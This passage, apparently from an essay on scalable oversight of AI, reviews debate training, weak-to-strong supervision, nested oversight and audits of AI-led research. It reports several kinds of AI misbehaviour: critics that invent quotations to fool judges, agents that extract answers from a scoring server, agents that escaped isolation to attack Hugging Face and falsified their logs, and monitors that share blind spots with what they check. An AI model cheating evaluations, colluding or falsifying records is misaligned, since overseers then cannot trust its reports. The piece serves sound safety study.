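Even with the word limit, the critic learned to dispute correct solutions. It was instructed to confirm them, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, so it later stopped conceding and looked for objections, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Reward could also push a model toward correct answers. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training largely overrode the instruction, because solving the problem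 was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, however, since a model that had acquired a hidden goal in training might not give it up so easily.

The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to what it had been with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply had made no difference, as Elasky and colleagues also found in their tests without training. Rebuttals may be worth adding mainly when the judge can't detect a false accusation by itself.

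The critic also has to improve along with the solver. In preliminary runs, using a critic that didn't learn gave no better results than using no critic. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, another possible safeguard, led to faster reward hacking than the baseline.

Wells and colleagues had a less reassuring result with a similar design. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the problem worsened during training. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems, and that Wells and colleagues had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, perhaps to leave it something to learn. A model with little left to learn about the mathematics may gain more from learning to persuade. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying one factor at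 a time, so the two results show that a critic can protect or exploit a judge, but only partly explain which will happen.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 answers and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, the selected answers won more often but were right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. The test used only ten programming questions, and its small gains in accuracy were not statistically significant. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models with the prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

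In all of this training research, the judge was an AI model and a program could check the answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on subjective questions. A failing judge would also be harder to notice. Without an answer key, a developer can still see that a critic wins nearly every debate, but not that the judge's verdicts are slowly becoming less accurate. To detect that decline, people would have to label new outputs throughout the training run.

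## Weaker models as supervisors of stronger ones

People can label new outputs during training only while they can still tell good work from bad. In one proposal for supervising models beyond that point, people check a model they understand, that model supervises a slightly stronger one, the stronger one supervises the next, and so on.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a version of this plan in which the models also do the safety research. People first establish that Agent 0 is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps produce the evidence about Agent 1, and Agent 1 helps produce the evidence about Agent 2. The hope is that each gap in capability is small enough for the earlier agent to manage. The plan requires a supervisor to improve a model more capable than itself, many times in a row.

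### Labels from a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a single step of weaker-to-stronger supervision at OpenAI, using a small model in place of people. They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. For comparison, they trained a separate copy of the large model on correct answers. The performance gap recovered uses the teacher's score as the baseline and this comparison model's score as the ceiling.

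Students almost always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40 per cent with a teacher close to their own size and almost nothing with the smallest teachers. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT reply people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent. This last result is the most relevant to AI judges, because a model that predicts people's preferences is a reward model.

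Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to abilities the student already has. A large model has learned from its training text to recognise a favourable film review, so the labels only have to show which of its many abilities to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this explanation mathematically but assumes that the strong model has relevant knowledge.

Whether the student copies the teacher's mistakes depends largely on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a teacher mislabels 200 of 1,000 film reviews. If the mistakes are scattered, no simple rule reproduces them, and the student will probably learn to recognise favourable reviews. If the mistakes come from taking every sarcastic review literally, the student can easily learn to do the same. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes the general point that a student inherits the errors it can represent and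 may filter out the rest. A teacher that is right 80 per cent of the time can therefore supervise better than one that is right 85 per cent of the time, if the second teacher's errors are easier to learn.

Longer training can also make the student copy its teacher more. A student that fitted unlimited labels perfectly would reproduce its teacher and recover none of the gap. In the preference task, students much stronger than their teachers often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the examples. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites later research in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the gain.

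Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the recovery on language questions from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The method favours the student's predictions over the teacher's labels, which is sensible when the student is usually right. If people were supervising a model that was confidently wrong, the same method would reinforce its mistake.

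Newer models have long surpassed these 2023 models, but two of the paper's own reservations still matter. The first is that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, but GPT-4 had never learned to imitate small models. A future model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so it may copy a human supervisor's errors more readily. The second is that the tested models had probably been trained on questions like the test questions, and knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out.

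### Several steps in a row

Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of teachers, with two models of intermediate size between the first teacher and the final student. This helped on chess, where large gaps between teacher and student had been the problem. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on predicting preferences.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got more from a chain by discarding doubtful labels. They trained a small network to estimate from a teacher's internal activations whether its label was right, and kept only the labels with the highest estimates. The first teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, solved just 6.9 per cent of a set of chess puzzles. The final student, Qwen3-14B, did far better:

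| Source of the student's training labels | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| First teacher, unfiltered | 38.1% |
| Chain of models, unfiltered | 39.1% |
| First teacher, filtered | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, the last model before the student, filtered | 46.1% |
| Chain of models, filtered | 48.2% |
| The dataset's own answers | 40.0% |

Most of the student's advantage over one trained on the official answers came from the filter's choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the puzzles chosen from the first teacher's labels but used the official answers to them, the student still solved 43.6 per cent. The chosen puzzles tended to be easier, but a random selection of the same difficulty didn't help a student of this size, so difficulty doesn't explain the gain. A chess program also rated some of the teacher's "wrong" moves above the official ones. But the filter had to learn from puzzles with known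 answers, and it became less reliable when the researchers applied it to a different kind of task. It therefore needs correct answers to similar tasks, which may not exist for the work people most need help with.

### Oversight as a contest

In these experiments, the student doesn't resist its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model a supervisor whose opponent tries to defeat it. They call the supervisor the Guard and the stronger model Houdini, and give each an Elo rating for its side of the game. The Guard wins with probability

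*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*ᴳ)/400))

where *E*ₕ is Houdini's rating and *E*ᴳ is the Guard's. Equal ratings give 50 per cent, and a Guard 400 points behind wins 9 per cent of the time.

A second part of the model relates skill at the game to general ability, which the researchers measured with Chatbot Arena ratings. Below some level of general ability, an AI can't play the game at all, and above a higher level, its play stops improving. Between the two, its game rating rises linearly with general ability. The slope can differ for Guards and Houdinis, so a general improvement in AI may help one side more than the other.

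In nested scalable oversight, each supervised model becomes the Guard (the overseer) in the next step, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances that each step succeeds. Using more steps narrows the capability gap at each step but adds opportunities to fail.

Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and both sides' game ratings rise point for point with ability. Suppose also that the game favours Guards, so that a Guard rates 400 points above a Houdini of equal ability. The formula then gives:

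| Steps | Guard's rating compared with Houdini's at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 behind | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | Level | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 320 ahead | 86% | 23% |

Four steps work best here, but they still fail two times in three. If the Guard had no advantage in the game, a single step would be best and would succeed only about 1 per cent of the time. Intermediate supervisors therefore help when catching bad behaviour is easier than hiding it, but they can't make up for a game that favours the other side.

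Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings by having language models play four games. With the best number of steps and a rating gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent for finding a backdoor in computer code and 9.4 per cent for stopping an AI's escape in a simulated war game. The debate figure is only 1.7 percentage points above chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability on three of four question sets, and on the main set stronger debaters were no harder to judge.

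If a chain needed two debates, each with an independent 51.7 per cent chance of success, both would succeed 26.7 per cent of the time (0.517 × 0.517). *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a chain of two fails less often than independence implies if errors at the two steps tend to occur together. For example, two steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time both succeed 64 per cent of the time if they are independent, and 80 per cent if they always fail together. Shared errors weaken a panel of judges because no member corrects the others, but they make a chain more reliable because one failure is enough to break it, so a second failure in the same chain does no further harm.

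The researchers extrapolated these figures from single contests between models that newer ones have surpassed, and they never ran a whole chain. They also prompted the models to act as adversaries, and a model with its own hidden goal might behave differently. The figures are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a real chain would succeed.

### Methods that people did not devise

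A better training method would improve the odds at each step. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents find one. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 0.97 of it. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000.

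The 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to suit the test questions. On two other tasks, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

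Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a gain of half a point, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account describes one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. The researchers tested only one simple way of reading the larger model's preferences, so a better attempt might succeed. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them.

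Some agents gamed the task. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. In coding, an agent ran the programs to see which worked. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and agents found new ones after each repair.

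Wen and colleagues report that methods relying on patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the separate, harder test questions, so testing on new questions would not have exposed all of them. Someone had to read the methods to check whether they used the weak teacher at all. This is much easier than designing a better method, and the researchers say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than devising them would have.

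One of the stranger methods uses four measurements to check how well each training example's label fits the examples the strong model treats as similar, then keeps the best-fitting half. Few people might have thought of combining these measurements, but an expert can still follow each one and remove it to see what happens. Anthropic warns that later methods may be much harder to follow, and calls the possible result "alien science". Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work legible. That would help if it produced methods people can test, but rewarding explanations that people find clear could also teach agents to write ones that are convincing whether or not they are accurate.

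In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up closer to the original proposal, in which a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 devised training to correct faults such as deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on safety benchmarks, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on this work, stresses that fixes were judged on benchmarks chosen in advance rather than by open-ended human judgement. People therefore had to define deception beforehand, and faults that no benchmark measured could remain.

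An AI monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, also did much of the checking. It read about 1,600 transcripts from the wider study and found attempts to cheat in 39. The agents in that study were mostly copies of Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts. It says this may not be true of future models.

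### How an early error travels

All the training experiments use correct answers twice, first to train a teacher or a filter and then to test whether the student improved. In a real chain, correct answers would be available only for the first use once the work was beyond human ability. Nobody could calculate the performance gap recovered, because that requires a comparison model trained on correct answers.

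An error at the beginning could then be hard to notice. Suppose a first AI judge, trained on human labels, gives 200 wrong verdicts in 1,000. Of these, 120 are scattered, and 80 come from approving any safety report that describes many tests. In an ideal case, a second model trained on its verdicts filters out the scattered errors but copies the rule, so accuracy rises from 80 to 92 per cent. A third model trained on the second's verdicts copies the rule too, and accuracy stays at 92 per cent. The supervisors now agree almost perfectly, and all of them approve the same bad reports.

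A flawed test of one agent can also lead to errors in assessing the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of an agent that names an evaluation file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. If that model, Agent 1, recognises the test and behaves well for that reason, people may approve it and let it help assess Agent 2. The paper gives a similar warning about measures of success, which people currently choose. If an agent proposes a flawed measure, all later research that aims for a high score on it inherits the flaw.

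Putting a person at the end of the chain helps only if that person can see more than the last model's conclusion. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that extra layers of judges add no information about the original work when each judge sees only what the layer below passes on. If Agent 1 leaves a failed test out of its report and Agent 2 summarises that report, even a careful reader of the summary can't discover the failure. The proof no longer applies when the layers also pass on evidence, such as records of what a model retrieved. People would therefore need access to the original test results at every step, and enough time to check some of them before the approved model starts supervising the next.

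## Checking AI analysts in safety investigations

Access to the original records helps only if someone can read them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate how the agents had behaved and reasoned. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they explain that other AI agents did most of the reading.

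### Who read the transcripts

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and many ran to several million tokens (short pieces of text). Even at one million tokens each, a person would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The researchers also had over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

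The researchers gave most of this material to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed further agents of their own. These AI analysts searched the full set of transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. They explained each passage they flagged and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analyst then read the top-rated passages and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions with the most notable examples. The researchers read many of the messages themselves, but mostly in parts of transcripts that an analyst had picked out.

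The analysts produced well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, reading them once without checking anything against the transcripts would take about 33 hours. For three of the 12 searches, the researchers didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

Spot checks were difficult too. A message or a line of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of context. The analysts' reports were hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Until their third visit, the researchers thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, but it was part of an agent's name. Wijk and colleagues say that in practice they had to defer to the analysts "to a substantial extent".

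The analysts could check more reliably whether they had all the relevant transcripts. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, and they drew 100 messages at random to see whether the set included the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analysts traced only three of those to agents in the set. OpenAI traced six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent. It then supplied a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the analysts found the exact action that wrote 93, identified a likely agent for six more, and failed to trace one.

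This check works fairly well even with unreliable analysts. An analyst that claims to have found a message's author has to point to the action, which a person can look up. If it misses an author who is in the set, the set looks less complete than it is, which is the safer mistake.

### The analysts' mistakes

The AI analysts made several mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the researchers asked an analyst to look for anything interesting, it found some useful examples, but many of its claims were wrong.

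The analysts also failed to notice, in their first search for deception, that some agents had falsified the record of their own actions. After the researchers came across examples, they searched separately for falsification and found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the falsification they found was small in scale and easy to spot once someone looked for it. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that the transcripts contain subtler cases.

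Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, and described the change as routine. The analyst's report didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it said the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the code's owner might have too. The second analyst was a poor check on the first because both were the same model.

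GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of it, and almost all the rest were copies of an internal research model. Some of the analysts were therefore reading about their own model's conduct. Wijk and colleagues saw no case of an analyst lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They also suggest that reading so many transcripts of agents working together against the rules could have made an analyst more inclined to do the same.

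An analyst from another developer would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let another company's model read its confidential transcripts. OpenAI had also given the researchers free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used about $400,000 worth.

METR's Frontier Risk Report from May 2026, which Wijk and colleagues cite, had already found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. The August investigation found the same weakness when agents helped analyse a real attack. These findings are consistent with the high detection rates that Hall and Thompson reported on MALT, because their auditors scored each transcript for a known kind of misbehaviour. Reconstructing what more than a thousand agents did over several days, and deciding which parts matter, is a much less defined task.

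Wijk and colleagues say the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI, and the reading time alone supports this. They also found that better prompts reduced some of the problems. But they think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, and they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

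### Which findings depend on the analysts

A reader can confirm that an agent did something by reading the passage where it happened, no matter who found it. A claim that agents rarely or never did something is harder to confirm, because its accuracy depends on how much the analysts missed.

One search looked for agents that considered alerting a person to the attack or to other misconduct. It returned ten cases, of which the researchers considered only three to six genuine, and none of the agents in these cases went on to alert anyone. If the analysts had missed nine out of ten genuine cases, there would have been at most about 60 among 1,300 transcripts, so agents would still have rarely considered it. The claim that no agent alerted anyone is much less secure, because an agent in one of the missed cases might have tried to.

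The same applies to the finding that agents seldom tried to hide their actions from people. The searches found only rare and fairly weak examples, and Wijk and colleagues warn that stronger ones may exist.

An estimate of the analysts' catch rate would make such findings easier to judge. It is barely practical to have people read a random sample of transcripts in full, since a transcript of a million tokens takes about 50 hours to read. A quicker test would be to insert passages that show the behaviour into copies of some transcripts and count how many the analysts find. Real examples might be harder to spot than inserted ones, as with errors planted in a human reviewer's workload.

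### A developer that rates itself

In the Hugging Face case, outsiders at least directed the AI analysts. For its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, Anthropic used its own models to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude does.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5.

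The ratings are based on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic says in its post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to produce the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI did.

The 26 per cent figure depends mostly on how the rater separated AL3 from AL4. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds of it was at AL3. If the rater wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4 and made no other mistakes, a true share of about 19 per cent would appear as 26. The low figure for February suggests that the error rate wasn't that high at the time, unless Claude was then collaborating on less than a tenth of the work. The rise since February is probably real, but its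 exact size is less certain.

People could check the ratings quite easily, because the staff who did the work know how much of it they directed. If staff rated 200 random tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, an estimated share of 26 per cent would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show whether Claude's were consistently too high or too low. Staff might misjudge their own contribution, but their mistakes would probably differ from Claude's.

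The human review Anthropic reported alongside the index concerns the agents' behaviour instead. About 30,000 agents at a time were working on research and engineering on its most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an AI monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked one decision in 47,000. That is roughly 21,000 blocks in a month, though the number doesn't show how many blocks were justified or how many harmful actions got through.

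A second system reads transcripts afterwards and sends about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases then go to people. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that it reads 50 to 100 million a week. If each case is a single transcript, people see about one in every one to two million.

No staff could read a large share of the transcripts, so people see only those that several layers of AI judges have already found suspicious. If one in a thousand unflagged transcripts contained misconduct that the AI judges had missed, reviewers reading a random 50 of them each week would take about 20 weeks on average to find the first case.

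### Comprehension audits

A person can supervise and approve an AI's work without understanding it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield make this point about Anthropic's "leads" level. They quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read another's output. They propose testing whether the people responsible for AI-written research understand it, and stopping the work if they don't.

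Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in open-source AI projects across 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of the earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for changes without them. These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before but spread them over much more code. Comments are only a rough guide to understanding, and open-source projects may differ from the private work of large developers.

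In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. It may include hundreds of separate runs by AI agents. The auditors study it first, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting that resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Staff may use software to find and display their work, but they can't ask an AI for the answers. How much they have to know depends on the subject:

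| Subject | What staff must show |
|---|---|
| Design, how the software behaves, how the work was done | Thorough understanding |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and evidence of proper care |
| Inner workings of the model, root causes of its behaviour | No more than experts in general understand |

Suppose AI agents have written a new filter for a model's training data. Staff would have to explain what the filter removes, why they chose it over the alternatives and how it can fail, but not why the resulting model became better at chess.

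Someone must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, though no single person has to know everything. They must also have understood the work when they approved it, so the auditors look for evidence from that time and ask staff to disclose anything they learned later. When the expert on an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the remaining team about two months to regain that knowledge if they want to keep building on the system.

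The result is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. One critical gap in knowledge is enough to fail. The developer must then pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until auditors confirm that staff have closed the gap. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's right to release anything, and the developer must withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

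Including internal use matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Rules that apply only to publicly released models would not have covered it.

The auditors can't examine everything, so they take a sample. If a share *f* of the work would fail and the auditors choose *n* pieces at random, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

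If a quarter of the work is below standard, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent is below standard, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend auditing some work at random and some because of warning signs, such as a drop in the time people spend reviewing AI output.

These numbers hold only if the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, 17 audits have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure when a quarter of the work is below standard. A sample that small also gives a poor estimate of the failure rate. Four failures in 17 audits would be consistent with a true rate between about 7 and 50 per cent.

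### Objections to the audits

One objection is that nobody fully understands how modern AI models work, so every audit would end in failure. The bottom row of the table is meant to address this, but it leaves some cases unclear, because staff may explain a training method perfectly and still be unable to say whether it made the model deceptive. An audit can therefore establish that staff know what they did without establishing that the result is safe.

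Staff might also cram for the meeting. Short notice and the auditors' freedom to ask follow-up questions make cramming harder. Bodkin and colleagues also want to protect staff from punishment so that they have less reason to bluff. That protection may be weaker than it sounds, because a team whose failure delays a major release will face pressure from colleagues even if nobody mentions the audit in a performance review.

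A developer may also blame its engineers for work it pushed them to automate. To prevent this, the proposal makes understanding a shared responsibility and directs the consequences at the organisation. Bodkin and colleagues also expect accountability to help, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

The auditors could become superficial for the same reason as the staff. To prepare for a meeting about hundreds of agent runs, they would probably use AI to find the important parts, as the METR and Redwood researchers did. The proposal allows this but requires auditors to base their opinions on their own understanding. Their task is easier than an investigation, because they can question the people responsible and only have to find out whether those people know the answers. But they may never ask about something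 the AI left out of its summary.

Developers racing one another might gradually weaken the standard, and Bodkin and colleagues consider legal requirements the strongest protection against this. They acknowledge that nobody has tried the audits, that the grading criteria are immature, and that few independent organisations have the necessary expertise. They suggest starting with a pilot that wouldn't bind the developer to stop any work.

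### Who can check from outside

An outside review depends on what the developer lets the reviewers see and publish. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. OpenAI also set the dates. The review didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and they had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves.

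The original plan was a single two-day visit. If the investigation had ended there, the researchers would have had to rely on transcripts that covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back twice, but it could have declined.

The researchers could describe the terms of the review, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers can't see what was removed but can learn whether the reviewers think it matters, though they still have to trust the reviewers.

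METR takes no payment for such work, but it accepts free use of the models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge another limit on its independence. They knew that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Bodkin and colleagues see the same conflict of interest in any auditor that needs a developer's permission to return.

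METR had longer access at Anthropic. For a review published in November 2026, it interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI. The review provides outside evidence on a question close to the one Anthropic's index covers, but it concerns the speed of progress rather than the share of work that Claude leads.

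Redactions limited how much detail METR could give about these estimates. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up as well. He may be right, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's estimates largely on trust.

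Embedded evaluators would have more continuous access. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will be able to see internal processes, systems and data much as employees do. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Embedded evaluators could look for missing transcripts themselves instead of waiting for another invitation. Neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand the work, but Bodkin and colleagues think the same evaluators could run comprehension audits.

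Both commitments are voluntary, as is the accord that six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed at the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. States are starting to impose legal duties. Bodkin and colleagues list Illinois's 2026 audit law and New York's legislation among the rules already leading developers to add safety procedures. But they know of no published scheme, voluntary or compulsory, that makes further development depend on whether the people responsible understand what they are building.
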